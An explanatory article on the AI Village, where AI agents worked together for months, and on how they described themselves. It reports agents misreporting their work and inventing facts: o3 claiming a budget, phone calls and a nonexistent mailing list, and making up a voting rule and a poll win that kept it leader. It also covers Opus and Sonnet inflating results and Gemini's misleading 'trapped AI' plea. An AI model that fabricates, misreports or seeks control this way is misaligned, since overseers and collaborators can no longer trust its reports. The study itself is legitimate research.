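# How Claude, GPT, o3 and Gemini agents described themselves in the AI Village

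## How the AI Village works and where its agents describe themselves

The AI Village is an experiment in which AI models from several developers work together on open-ended tasks for months. Each model has a computer with internet access, a memory that it writes for itself and access to a shared group chat. Sage, a non-profit, runs the project under the name AI Digest, and anyone can watch it on the web. Most of the participants are Anthropic's Claudes, OpenAI's GPTs or Google DeepMind's Geminis. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model outside the GPT line, joined in the first month. The models differ in how they talk about their abilities, mistakes, feelings and role. The project also records their actions, so outsiders can compare what the models said about themselves with what they did.

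Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI progress, recalls in *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025) that he proposed the idea to Sage in August 2024. The following year, he gave $100,000 towards its computing costs, and three staff members kept the project going. The Village opened on 1 April 2025 according to AI Digest's FAQ, or on 2 April according to the card for the project's public dataset, which counts that date as Day 1.

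The Village started with four agents, each a running copy of a model with its own computer, accounts and memory. AI Digest's summary of the opening task, a charity fundraiser, lists them as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o was the least capable. A week in, Adam Binksmith reported in *Introducing the AI Village* (2025) that it kept pausing itself, once for 12 hours, and that he did not know why. According to the timeline on AI Digest's website, GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o on 15 April, o3 replaced o1 a day later, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 April. Staff kept the number at four until 18 August 2025, when they added Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 for a total of seven. After that, new models mostly joined without replacing old ones. The Village had more than 15 agents by June 2026 and 27 by August, with 11 more in a side Village open to people.

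The working day grew too, from two hours to three on 18 July 2025 and to four on 22 October. By July 2026, according to the newsletter AI Village, the agents ran from nine to five, Pacific time, every weekday. Each agent therefore ran for four times as many hours a week in the summer of 2026 as in the spring of 2025.

### From prompt to action

A language model by itself takes in text and images and puts out text. The scaffolding, meaning the software around the model, turns that text into actions. According to *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026), this happens in a loop that begins when the scaffolding assembles a prompt. The prompt opens with a staff-written description of the situation and the available tools, and a reminder of the current goal. Next comes the agent's memory, followed by recent chat messages from other agents and the agent's own latest actions, along with the thoughts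 it produced while taking them.

The model answers in a fixed format that picks a tool from a menu, for example to click at certain coordinates, type text or post a chat message. The Village's server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and sends it back in a new prompt, and the model chooses again. An agent's report on its own work is therefore based on screenshots and on text it has already written. If it misreads a screenshot, it may post a false report without intending to deceive.

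Staff set a task, called the goal, for the whole Village, usually on a Monday and for a week or more. Some goals are collaborative, such as organising an event, and others are contests. Occasionally staff let the agents choose their own. Binksmith says staff otherwise send one to four steering messages a week, all visible in the chat.

### Memory

The whole prompt has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. So after about 40 actions, the scaffolding prompts the agent to use a tool named "consolidate". The agent writes down what it wants to keep, the scaffolding appends this to the existing memory, and a new session begins. In the new session, the agent has its notes but only a limited history of the events behind them. When the memory passes a maximum length, the scaffolding prompts the agent to rewrite all of it in shorter form. The memory carries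 over from one goal to the next for as long as the agent stays in the Village.

Staff also set a minimum length for the rewritten memory, so that no agent erases most of its memory in one rewrite. On 25 May 2026, when the day's goal was to improve one's memory, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to cut about 13,500 characters to about 4,000, and the software refused because the minimum was 7,500. The limit applies only to the forced rewrite; an ordinary entry can be as short as the agent likes. The account in AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) was written by a Claude model and may contain errors, but it quotes Gemini's chat message about the limit at length.

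Christine Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes what is lost when notes are shortened in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026). A note that the agent checked a document thoroughly can survive several rewrites while the doubts attached to it disappear, and in the next session the agent treats the note as settled. Agents also forget things. Binksmith mentions some that stopped recording that they had a Twitter account and never posted again. Agents can ask about past days with a search tool, but another model writes the answer and reads only the chat transcript.

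An agent's notes about itself can also come from other agents. On that day in May, Claude Opus 4.7 explained in the chat why it had sent the same feedback twice: "rules in memory don't run themselves". In November 2026, the memory shown in AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, the profile of a different agent, included nearly the same sentence in its list of lessons, along with Gemini's finding about the length limit. Sonnet 4.6 probably took both from the other agents.

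### What differed between agents, and when

Binksmith calls the scaffolding "pretty much the same" for all agents, but the exceptions matter when comparing model families. Because the Gemini agents kept making the same mistakes, staff had by June 2026 given them two extra instructions, to look up an element's pixel coordinates before clicking on it and never to make more than one tool call in a response. GPT-5.2's memory from 11 November 2026, in AI Digest's *GPT-5.2*, also lists the coordinate rule among its own guardrails. Either staff had extended the rule to other agents by then or GPT-5.2 picked it up in the Village, so a rule that looks like an agent's own caution may come from a prompt.

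From April to August 2025, any viewer could write in the group chat. Viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. When o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the early Claudes wrote about themselves in those months, viewers could answer, encourage or tease them immediately. Staff closed the chat to viewers once newer models could manage without help, and later chat messages went mainly to other agents.

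As the Village grew, staff usually split the chat into two rooms. On 25 May 2026 they assigned Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to #best and all other agents to #rest. They wanted to watch the strongest model of each leading developer without distraction from its predecessors, but every agent could also see from the names how the staff ranked it. By November 2026 there were more rooms, including #deliberation, where only the two agents leading that month's goal could post.

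In the winter of 2025–26, after agents had become able to contact strangers outside the Village unprompted, staff changed the prompts to stop them. Under the rule in force by June 2026, an agent must submit the recipient and text through a tool before it writes to a person or posts on a site meant for people. Staff approve the request if the message offers the recipient substantial value. They introduced this check because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first or to message AI agents elsewhere.

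From July 2026, staff gave many agents individual goals. GPT-5.2 had to collect YouTube views, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which arrived on 9 July, had to build relationships with agents outside the Village. An agent's account of its role in the second half of 2026 therefore has to be read alongside its assignment.

### Where the agents describe themselves

Self-presentation means anything an agent says or writes, in any channel, about its own abilities, results, mistakes, feelings or role. The term is neutral on whether the agent feels anything. The five main channels have different readers.

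| Channel | What agents write there | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | Progress reports, offers, disputes, apologies | Agents in the same room, staff, viewers of the website |
| Memory | Who the agent is, its duties, what it has finished | The same agent in every later prompt; visitors to its profile; researchers |
| Chain of thought | Reasoning before an action | The same agent for the rest of the session; viewers, sometimes only as another model's summary |
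| Emails, forum and blog posts | Introductions, requests, thanks | People outside, and staff beforehand where the approval rule applies |
| Questionnaires | Taglines, biographies, self-ratings | Staff and visitors to the profile |

The memory is the most useful of these for seeing what an agent takes itself to be, since the agent acts on it. The notes in AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Luna* open with the agent's name and email address, then give its "current intention", which in November 2026 was to wait for an assignment. However, AI Digest publishes these notes online, and since May 2026 many agents have moved most of their notes into files on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and kept only a short guide in the memory itself.

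The public can also read the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before it acts. AI Digest's feed of agents' memories shows a temporary agent, the "Fine-tuned Leader", working out what to write down on Day 423. It reminds itself to keep file names and colleagues' contributions, and never to open the Village's website, where it could have read the other agents' thoughts. It is unclear whether such text reveals the causes of an agent's behaviour, and the Gemini cases raise this question most sharply.

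The agents' emails and posts reach strangers who may know nothing about how the Village works. In *Tagged for OEG Connect*, on an open education forum, a recipient shared an agent's thank-you email, including a footer stating that the sender is an AI system and that all conversations appear online. Blog posts can give a more flattering picture. In *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, posting as gemini-3-1-pro, told readers that the agents collaborated "entirely on our own". This overstates their independence, because staff choose the goals, send steering messages and decide on outreach.

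The questionnaires ask each agent for its favourite books, a self-portrait, personality scores and a description of what it is like to be that agent. According to the profiles, each agent filled in its worksheet alone on its first day, before it met the others. The dates do not fit this account for some agents. GPT-5.2 joined on 12 December 2025 and GPT-5.5 on 27 April 2026, but the recordings of both worksheets date from 5 September 2026, a Saturday evening outside working hours. Staff may have put the questions to fresh copies without memories. If they did not, the agents answered after months in the Village. In either case, the answers are weak evidence about the agents' inner lives. In AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the agent itself writes that some of its answers are "earnest and some are probably confabulated", and that it cannot always tell which.

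### The public record and its limits

For more than a year, people could read the record only on the website. After an agent emailed the well-known programmer Rob Pike, the blogger Simon Willison noticed that the page for Day 265 loaded what looked like full transcripts, and he saved them to reconstruct the episode. In mid-2026 AI Digest released nearly all of the record as a download for researchers, who have to apply for access. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* (2026) holds about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memory entries and 1.14 million single steps of computer use with screenshots. If an agent says in the chat that it has sent an email, a researcher can check the screenshots.

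AI Digest warns in its data card that agents, especially older models, sometimes misread or misreport what happened, and that researchers should treat an agent's narration "as a claim, not ground truth". It also asks researchers to read a dated list of scaffolding changes before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time, because a new habit may come from a new prompt. However, the scaffolding's code is not public, and AI Digest has withheld the logs with the exact prompts. The daily summaries can also repeat an agent's false claims, because the models that wrote them could not see inside the computer sessions. Claude models wrote most of the summaries and agents' life stories on the website, including those about agents from other model families.

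Comparisons between model families are also limited because the Village normally runs one copy of each model, and that copy's behaviour may depend as much on its particular history as on the model. The closest thing to a repeat was a second Claude Opus 4.5, which ran for four months in different scaffolding. Binksmith reports that staff noticed no major difference in competence, but this is an impression and does not show whether the two copies described themselves alike.

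The agents have also spent unequal time in the Village and sent messages at different rates. By November 2026 GPT-5.2 had been active for 1,469 hours and had sent 10,096 messages. GPT-5.5 had 1,064 hours and 3,186 messages, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.5*, and GPT-5.6 Luna had 770 hours and 372 messages. In a chart of 38 agents on Claude Fable 5.1's profile, DeepSeek-V3.2 sent 20.8 messages an hour, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.2. A search of the chat for revealing remarks will therefore find more from the talkative agents, regardless of what the quiet ones are like.

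Accounts of the agents also depend on what people chose to report. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* (2025) explains that staff used software to summarise 60 hours of footage from five channels of the first fundraiser, then drew their findings from the summaries. Shoshannah Tekofsky, a member of staff, wrote nine of the twelve posts that the AI Village newsletter published from August 2025 to July 2026, so much of what outsiders know about the agents' personalities depends on her judgement. Some observers also came with expectations, such as Kokotajlo, who suggested in 2025 that the Village might show OpenAI's o-series models to be more power-hungry and manipulative than the Claudes. Fans on Twitter and the project's Discord server share the funny and alarming moments, and a day when an agent reported its work accurately seldom makes a good post. By November 2026 AI Digest was offering outsiders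 grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to go through the data themselves.

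## o3 presents itself as the team's leader

After the first fundraiser, staff let the four agents choose their next goal. The agents wanted to write an interactive story. When staff suggested that this would be easy for them, the agents combined it with an idea from Twitter, and the goal became "Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person". On 18 June 2025, 23 people by the staff's count met in Dolores Park, San Francisco, to hear the story and vote on how it continued. A Claude model's day-by-day summary on AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* put the number at about 25. While looking for the venue, which was its job, o3 claimed to have a budget, a phone and a list of contacts, but it had none of them.

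### A budget, a phone and a mailing list

GPT-4.1 wrote the story, *Resonance*, in the chat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet copied it into slides, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made pictures. o3 started looking for a Bay Area venue on a budget that nobody had given it. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village* (2025), Binksmith put that budget at $2,000 and recalled the agents ranking expensive places in spreadsheets by wheelchair access and audio-visual equipment. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 sent only one email to a venue in 26 days, Sonnet sent three, and Claude Opus 4, which arrived a week into the goal, sent four. Sonnet began negotiating with one venue before learning that it cost $7,500.

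The agents then tried free venues. When the Oakland library did not answer their emails, Opus concluded that someone would have to phone. None of the agents could speak or hear, and they had no software set up to do either. Opus recognised that it couldn't make the call, and Sonnet emailed the staff to ask them to do it. o3 told the others that it would handle the calls. Binksmith also remembered a message, apparently from o3, in which the agent claimed to be on the phone with one of his colleagues at that moment. A viewer in the chat offered to ring the library, then pointed out that the agents could book online.

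All three agents had similar computers and tools, so the difference came from what each believed or claimed about itself. AI Digest saw the phone call as the clearest example of a wider pattern that season, in which the agents that best understood their own situation also made things up the least.

o3 even had a human name for a while. A viewer suggested that venues might take emails signed "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" for spam, and the agents thought up pseudonyms. o3 became Olivia Zhao, and the others used the name in their own chat.

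The invention that took the most time was a mailing list of 93 people, which o3 mentioned along with a "personal alumni slack", a chat group for former students. o3 told Sonnet to look up the list, but Sonnet thought it was supposed to create it and made an empty file with 93 in its name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents, although viewers told them repeatedly that the list had never existed. o3 reported SHA-256 hashes, which are checksums calculated from a file's contents, for files that didn't exist. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and collected the addresses of the agents and the staff's help desk. On 13 June, Binksmith told the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated the sign-ups and that all of them had then saved those sign-ups to memory. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, estimated that the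 episode took up more than eight hours of every agent's time.

Three days before that message, staff had ended the search for a venue and told the agents to pick a public park. o3 chose Dolores Park immediately. Two days before the event, Opus opened the real sign-up form and found that eight people had signed up. Sonnet's tweets brought in Larissa Schiavo, who volunteered to run the event on site. Staff suspected afterwards that the venue search would have gone better with a Claude in charge. But they did not rerun the search, and the Claudes together had sent only seven emails to venues and believed in the list as firmly as o3 did.

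### The vote

By then o3 was calling itself "ops lead" (head of operations). Binksmith thought o3 had come up with the title while the agents were discussing their roles. From then on it was keen to instruct the others. Near the end of the event goal, viewers in the chat urged the agents to hold an election on whether to keep o3 or choose a new leader.

Opus voted for a new leader and Sonnet voted to keep o3. Gemini was stuck in a computer session and did not vote in time. Binksmith recalled that o3 did not vote either, leaving the count at one each. o3 then announced that under the stated rules a missing vote counted for the current leader, so it would stay, although nobody had stated any such rules. Tekofsky adds in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that some remained unconvinced and that o3 then drew up a list of pros and cons to support its preferred option.

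Viewers then suggested a public vote on the leadership, and the question was added to a feedback survey about the event. When viewers asked for the result, o3 said it had won, though it had not looked at the responses. Sonnet checked them and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3.

AI Digest's *Holiday*, which covers the following week, reports that the nine votes "against o3" were for rotating the leadership, and that the remaining support was scattered among individual agents. Binksmith also remembered the result as a vote for rotation. The respondents had turned down a permanent leader, and under their plan o3 would still get a turn. Thirteen responses are too few to show much about what viewers in general wanted, but o3 had clearly not won.

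o3 accepted the result and set up the rota itself. Sonnet would lead from 24 to 29 June, followed by Opus, Gemini and finally o3, a week each. AI Digest quotes a poem from that time, without naming its author, in which the speaker "crowned the memo as my throne" and has now handed the ribbon on. It is almost certainly o3's.

o3 kept inventing things after it gave up the title. On 25 June, while a viewer was promoting a framework for organising agents' work, o3 claimed that the team had tracked the framework's metrics since March and had become 18% faster, although the Village only opened in April. When pressed, o3 said the supporting document existed only in its private drafts, which nobody else could check. Opus and Sonnet said they had never seen it.

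### How a placeholder becomes a belief

Tekofsky thinks many of these inventions start as placeholders. When o3 can't find information it needs, such as a name for a form, it makes something up so that the work can go on, much as programmers fill a test page with sample customers. o3 then writes the invented item into its memory, perhaps with a remark that it is a placeholder. If o3 loses that remark when it shortens its notes, as it lost the doubts in Kozobarich's account, it later takes the invented item for a fact.

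The error could then spread through the Village. o3 mentioned the item in the chat, the other agents copied it into their memories, and their later messages seemed to confirm it. Four sets of notes included the 93-person list as real by the time viewers denied that it existed.

To find out whether o3 would invent things without a long history behind it, staff gave agents empty memories and simple tasks. When they asked for a Twitter account, o3 got stuck and proposed a made-up name and password. When they asked for a personal website, it made one up about a fictional person, Alex Doe. Tekofsky writes that none of the other agents has this habit, and that o3's placeholders are often unusually plausible. While she was working on the article, o3 invented data again, noting in its memory that it had created "synthetic" data after failing to find the real data.

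These tests support the first step of the explanation, because o3 filled gaps with invented data even when its memory was empty. Its months in the Village therefore can't be the only cause. The forgetting is harder to demonstrate because it happens over several sessions. Tekofsky's team compared how often different models invented data and then forgot it was fake, but she describes o3's result only as "a lot" and gives no rate. Binksmith had the impression that o3 hallucinated more and more over time, which fits the explanation, but he was unsure whether its memory or its personality was responsible.

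The mechanism also doesn't explain the most suspicious episodes. o3 did not have to forget anything to invent a voting rule at the last moment or announce a poll result it had never looked up. The mechanism is also a doubtful explanation for the claim about the phone, because Opus and Sonnet had just shown in the same chat that the agents could not make calls.

Staff wrongly doubted o3 at least once. In August 2025 the agents asked for help finding an "Environment Matrix" sheet from one of their projects. Staff couldn't find it either and assumed it was another invention. Tekofsky reports in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* that the file existed and o3 had forgotten to name it. Her list of things o3 did invent includes merchandise sales. Staff had good reason to expect o3 to make things up by then, which made it harder for them to recognise a true statement.

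### Spreadsheets and a repository

In the second half of 2025, o3's central position depended more on documents and software than on a title. From 18 July the agents spent about four weeks designing a benchmark, a set of tests for AI agents, and trying it on themselves. o3 took charge of the master tracking sheet and logged the others' progress while doing few of the tests. Tekofsky describes it working through 856 rows of a spreadsheet for weeks. During the next goal, a contest to complete as many games as possible, it spent the week scrolling through old records looking for a missing sheet. Another time it insisted that it owned Opus's account at Typeform, a survey service, and that the account needed an upgrade so the agents could survey more people.

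AI Digest's profile *o3* counts how often the agent directed others. o3 made 192 requests of other agents and received 51. The others agreed to 96% of its requests and carried out 71%. Ten of the seventeen agents in the profile's comparison sent more messages an hour than o3, so its influence did not come from talking the most.

o3 could also describe some of its own faults. In the week of 29 September the goal was for the agents to give each other therapy. o3 reported that it tended to blame outside bugs when its own approach might be flawed, and it asked teammates to check whether anyone else could reproduce a problem. A check of that kind in June might have ended the search for the mailing list on the first day. Elsewhere on the profile, a questionnaire asks what sets it apart from other language models, and o3 answers that it is less afraid of saying "I don't know". Its conduct in the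 Village suggests the opposite.

The repository that occupied the whole Village in November began as part of the October goal of reducing global poverty. o3 wrote data formats and checking scripts for a pipeline that turned a spreadsheet of benefit programmes into data for a web tool. On 31 October, it needed to add two spaces to one line of the file that controlled automatic publishing on GitHub. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can*, the web editor would not save the change, and the access tokens that o3 generated were repeatedly cut short. Claude Opus 4.1 corrected its own copy but could not upload it, and GPT-5 had no login. The agents spent the last day of the goal on the problem without fixing it.

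On 17 November staff told the agents to start blogs on Substack. They did, but AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* also records nine days of debugging a GitHub workflow in that period. The debugging ended when the agents discovered that the same files and web pages looked different on each agent's computer, which they called "divergent realities". o3 had built much of the pipeline and issued the tokens for it, so its claim to be in charge of the software was largely true, unlike its earlier claims to have a phone and a budget. The problem was that the other agents left their assigned goal to help.

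In its final memory, from 28 November, o3 describes itself as "DevOps custodian" (DevOps is the work of running and publishing software) and "divergence cartographer". It puts its time in the Village at about 587 hours over 241 days, but AI Digest's counter shows 520 hours, and o3 joined on Day 15. The profile's life story presents it at the end as the team's essential infrastructure backbone. Tekofsky explains that staff retired o3 because it had repeatedly spread hallucinated information for months.

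### How the other agents treated leadership

The other agents at the time mostly took instructions. On AI Digest's chart of who directs whom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 all received more requests than they gave. Sonnet voted to keep o3 in charge, then opened the survey and corrected o3's result. Opus voted for a change but did not propose itself as the sole permanent leader. Tekofsky describes both Claude models cheering o3's technical advice, which then did not work.

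Gemini 2.5 Pro asked other agents for about as much as they asked of it, and it could be forceful. In October, after Reddit blocked the agents' attempts to post, it announced that the team was in a "Sunk Cost Trap" and ordered everyone to switch to emailing charities, which they did. Gemini justified this with a principle about the work, whereas o3 was more likely to appeal to a role or resource it said it had. Tekofsky found no agent other than o3 that kept insisting on being the central point of coordination.

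### Power-seeking or a habit of filling gaps

Tekofsky thought o3 had volunteered as leader, owner or bottleneck too often for it to be a coincidence. In her November 2025 article, she wrote that o3 seemed almost to be performing "baby's-first-power-seeking". In AI safety, power-seeking means an AI system trying to gain more influence or control than its task requires. Researchers worry about it because influence is useful for almost any aim.

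The best evidence for her reading is that the invented rule and the invented poll result both kept o3 in charge. A merely confused agent should sometimes make mistakes that harm its own position. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Binksmith for The Cognitive Revolution, could imagine the rule being a random hallucination, but found it harder to excuse o3 announcing a result without checking it. Binksmith said the behaviour had made him less keen to use o3 for his own work. He was still not sure it was scheming, and thought the ruling might be one more case of o3 making up something that sounded businesslike.

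Power-seeking is a poor explanation for much of o3's other behaviour. o3 gained nothing from Alex Doe or from the hashes for missing files. The imaginary budget made o3's job harder, because it led the agents to places they could not pay for. o3 gave up the leadership once Sonnet had checked the survey, and then put itself last in the rota. It agreed to all 51 requests from other agents and carried out 82% of them, a higher rate than they achieved on its requests to them.

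Staff could not tell from o3's reasoning whether it was lying deliberately. When Tekofsky wrote the November article, they had not seen any agent state in its chain of thought that it intended to lie and then do so. Staff later reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something, such as a web address or an action it had not taken, and then did it. Tekofsky does not break the 64 down by agent, so some may be o3's. Even if none are, that would not show that o3's false claims were honest mistakes, because a summary can omit an intention and a model can produce a convenient falsehood without reasoning about it first.

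The title "ops lead" may have worked like a placeholder. o3 made it up, and if it stored the title in its memory, it would have read in every later prompt that it was the leader. An agent with such a note could easily assume that a missing vote goes to the leader and that phone calls are the leader's job. This would explain why so many of o3's inventions suited the role, even if it had no plan to gain power. This is a conjecture, which could be tested by putting an o3 with an empty memory into a team to see whether it took charge.

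The closest thing to that test happened by accident on 22 May 2025, when OpenAI's o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, replaced GPT-4.1. AI Digest's *o4-mini* describes it asking the whole team for status updates within minutes of arriving. It also told the others that the draft of *Resonance* was about 4,500 words long, although it had never opened the draft. Binksmith told it that it was making things up, and Claude Opus 4 replaced it the next day. In its three hours in the Village, o4-mini directed other agents at a higher net rate than any other model, with o3 second. Three hours is very little evidence, but o4-mini, a model related to o3, showed both of o3's habits before it had built up any history in the Village. This suggests that the habits came at least partly from the models themselves.

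## The merchandise contest and Gemini 2.5 Pro's plea for help

The agents worked on the story event together, which makes it hard to compare what each claimed with what each achieved. For their next goal, on 26 June 2025, Binksmith told Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to each open a merchandise shop and compete for the highest profit. All four eventually sold through Printful, which makes an item only after a customer orders it. On 16 July Binksmith checked the four accounts and posted the final figures in the chat, and AI Digest has published his message.

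| Agent | Orders by its own account | Orders on Printful | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 40 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 0 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none that it knew of | 4 | $106 | $22 |

The sums are small, and at least one customer was a regular in the chat, so the ranking is weak evidence of business skill. But every agent could look up its number of orders in its own account, and only Sonnet got it right. Binksmith thought that Opus had misread Printful's pages, and that o3 and Gemini had not checked theirs recently.

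### Opus counts 40 orders

Opus spent more than 75 minutes clicking Printful's "Create store" button, and tried other platforms, before a viewer, paleink, told it on 30 June that its shop's name was too long. It reported its first sale, an order of stickers, the same day. It then discovered Telegraph, where anyone can publish a page without verifying an email address, and posted more than 25 articles advertising the shop. In one headline, Opus announced nine orders in a single hour. In another article, it analysed an "evening rush hour" in which 47% of the orders supposedly arrived. That was weak evidence of a pattern, and Opus had also miscounted its orders.

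By the last day Opus's order count stood at 40, according to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a summary by a Claude model. Tekofsky later wrote that Opus inflated its results "two fold or more". By Binksmith's figures the excess was about two-thirds, so Tekofsky may have had other claims in mind. The usual explanation for the error is that Opus reportedly mistook the "(4) Orders" in the browser's title, which covered only active orders, for its total. That explanation is incomplete, because the mistake alone would have made its count too low.

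The "mystery discount" is harder to explain as a misread page. Opus told readers that customers were getting 38.5% off through some unexplained mechanism. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4*, a machine-written profile, traces the idea to odd prices Opus had noticed. On 14 July o3 went through Opus's checkout, found no such discount and published an article saying so. Opus replied that the exposé only added to the mystique, and it kept using the story to sell despite having the evidence. Because these were advertisements in a contest that rewarded profit, Opus may have held them to a different standard from a report to the staff. That doesn't excuse its count of 40, but nothing suggests it knew the number was false.

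At a viewer's suggestion, Opus also spent several days as a "dark overlord", calling the others minions and cackling in capital letters, until Binksmith asked it to stop. The episode shows how readily Opus would take on a role someone offered it, but is poor evidence of how it saw itself. Opus remained confident after dropping the character. In the days after the contest, when customers complained that most of the shirts came in a single size, it said it had fixed the problem, then found that its corrected shirt was available only in 5XL.

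### Sonnet's marketing and o3's missing sales

Sonnet counted its sales correctly but misreported its work. Tekofsky recounts that it reported sending outreach emails and having landing pages for visitors from Instagram and Google, and that a fan then emailed it to point out that none of this had happened. According to the contest summary, Sonnet did try to send some emails, but they bounced because it had written to "influencer.jp", which is not a real domain. It also believed it was running a Google Ads campaign, but the campaign never started, and the agents had no money for paid advertising.

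Sonnet therefore looks the most accurate of the four on order counts alone, but it exaggerated how much work it had done, while Opus exaggerated how well it was doing. The Claude models kept exaggerating in later goals.

The sources conflict on how o3 described its sales. Tekofsky includes merchandise sales among the things it made up, but gives no date or number. Binksmith wrote that o3 had eight orders "despite it thinking it had 0". On the last afternoon, o3 tried to place an order in its own shop but could not load the payment details before the deadline, which is consistent with believing it had sold nothing. It may have invented sales earlier in the contest and forgotten them. But by the end, o3, which had the worst reputation for making things up, was undercounting its sales. It was also the only agent to test a rival's claim by trying it out, and it was right, though it had an obvious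 motive to discredit Opus.

The agents' mistakes also appear in the public summary of the contest, which reports that o3 made no sales and Gemini listed no products. Both statements match what the agents believed but contradict the accounts on Printful.

### From failed clicks to "trapped"

Gemini was already having trouble with its computer in the holiday week before the contest. According to AI Digest, it accidentally tweeted its password while asking for technical help, and Twitter suspended the account. It then spent three days going through Firefox's source code until it fixed what it thought was a bug in the interface.

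On the first day of the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed Firefox's password manager for blocking Printful's sign-up form. On the second day, viewers filled the chat with invented market news that squirrel stocks had slumped and bears were rising. Gemini dropped its plan for a shirt with a neural network "blooming like a flower" and drew a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print. On 1 July it complained that XPaint, a drawing program, opened whenever it tried to move to the next step. A week later it could not reach the folder with its designs. It then reported that the terminal had failed, followed by the browser and Gmail.

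Some of these symptoms look like Gemini's own mistakes. Gmail seemed to merge the subject line into the recipient field, which is what an agent would see if it typed the subject without first clicking in the right box. Agents in the Village commonly blamed the software that summer. Opus had also mistaken its own error for a broken button, and o3 later concluded that Printful had no export function even though a viewer kept telling it where the button was. Gemini went further and concluded from its separate failures that its whole computer was collapsing.

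On 9 July, Gemini 2.5 Pro published a Telegraph article titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for ...". *Why we need a machine sociology #5* (Carrigan, 2026), a post on the sociologist Mark Carrigan's blog, reproduces the article's date and opening. Gemini called the article a message in a bottle and addressed it to anyone who could see it. It described itself as "paralyzed" and "completely isolated", unable to create a product or contact the administrators, and stressed that the cause was "a fundamentally broken environment", not a lack of effort.

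Much of this was wrong. Gemini had already emailed the help desk and ignored the staff's reply. It still shared a chat with three other agents, and it published the article from the computer it described as failing. It had opened its Printful shop about a week earlier, though it was probably right that it had no shirt on sale yet. One of the faults was also real, and staff later acknowledged that the scaffolding for its terminal had a problem at one point.

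Gemini's account dates the Gmail failure to 18:08 and the article to 18:15, about a quarter of an hour after the agents usually started work. That left little time for new failures to pile up that day, so Gemini was probably drawing on its memory, which listed every earlier failure as a bug. Its choice of Telegraph makes some sense, since Opus had been posting advertisements there for days.

Carrigan initially wondered whether this was the first well-documented case of a language model posting a public message that nobody had asked for, then listed earlier candidates, including a chatbot that flooded 4chan in 2022. In *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*, he also warns against reading the text as an accurate account of the failure or an expression of inner desperation. He suggests that the model may simply have picked up a developing trope. The wording supports him,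 because the bottle, the last resort and the plea to whoever finds the note are all familiar from castaway stories. A model that has concluded it is cut off has plenty of such stories to continue. This explains the style of the message but not why Gemini concluded it was cut off.

### The repair and the pep talk

The next day, two people came to help and examined Gemini's computer. One of them, Zak, found that the agent was clicking in the wrong places because it was not looking up coordinates properly. He and the other helper, Larissa, restarted the whole system. The extra coordinate rule for Gemini agents targets the same mistake.

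Staff also talked to Gemini. Tekofsky calls the conversation possibly the first AI mental health intervention, and says that "the power of pep talk" got Gemini to see that it was mostly failing to click buttons. *Saving Gemini*, a 2026 AI Village staff post, says that staff fixed the computer and talked with Gemini until it felt better. Gemini got a restarted machine, a technical correction and encouragement at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each helped. The contest summary says people had to step in several times because new problems appeared faster than they could solve the old ones.

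Its tone did change. Tekofsky compares the Gemini of the following weeks to the Little Engine That Could, the locomotive in an American children's book that keeps trying until it gets over a mountain. By September its memory contained instructions to itself not to lose heart or blame outside causes for technical problems. She thinks this helped in practice, because a discouraged Gemini would give up on reading its email, while one that saw itself as a plucky hero battling bugs might eventually answer it.

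In that description, Gemini still believes in the bugs. The pep talk seems to have changed how long it kept trying more than what it thought was wrong. Tekofsky attributes this to the agent's memory. If an agent's notes list 37 errors in the interface, it will expect the next misplaced click to be another one, and a single line from staff saying that the interface works does little to change that. When the agent shortens its notes, it is likely to keep the repeated item. Gemini went on to recruit other agents to its theory that the software was broken, and in 2026 it wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about an intelligent adversary inside its system.

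### Gemini's own account of the contest

After the contest, AI Digest published Gemini's first-person account, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, with corrections by the human editors between the paragraphs. It is a rare case in which people with access to the record checked an agent's long description of itself.

In the story, Gemini is a careful professional with bad luck. It decides "to be methodical" and compares two suppliers while the others rush ahead. When the invented market news arrives, it calls following the trend the only logical move. Then, for two weeks, it suffers "a cascade of system failures" while its rivals sell shirts. Help arrives, and with a day left, it hurries to list its bear merchandise.

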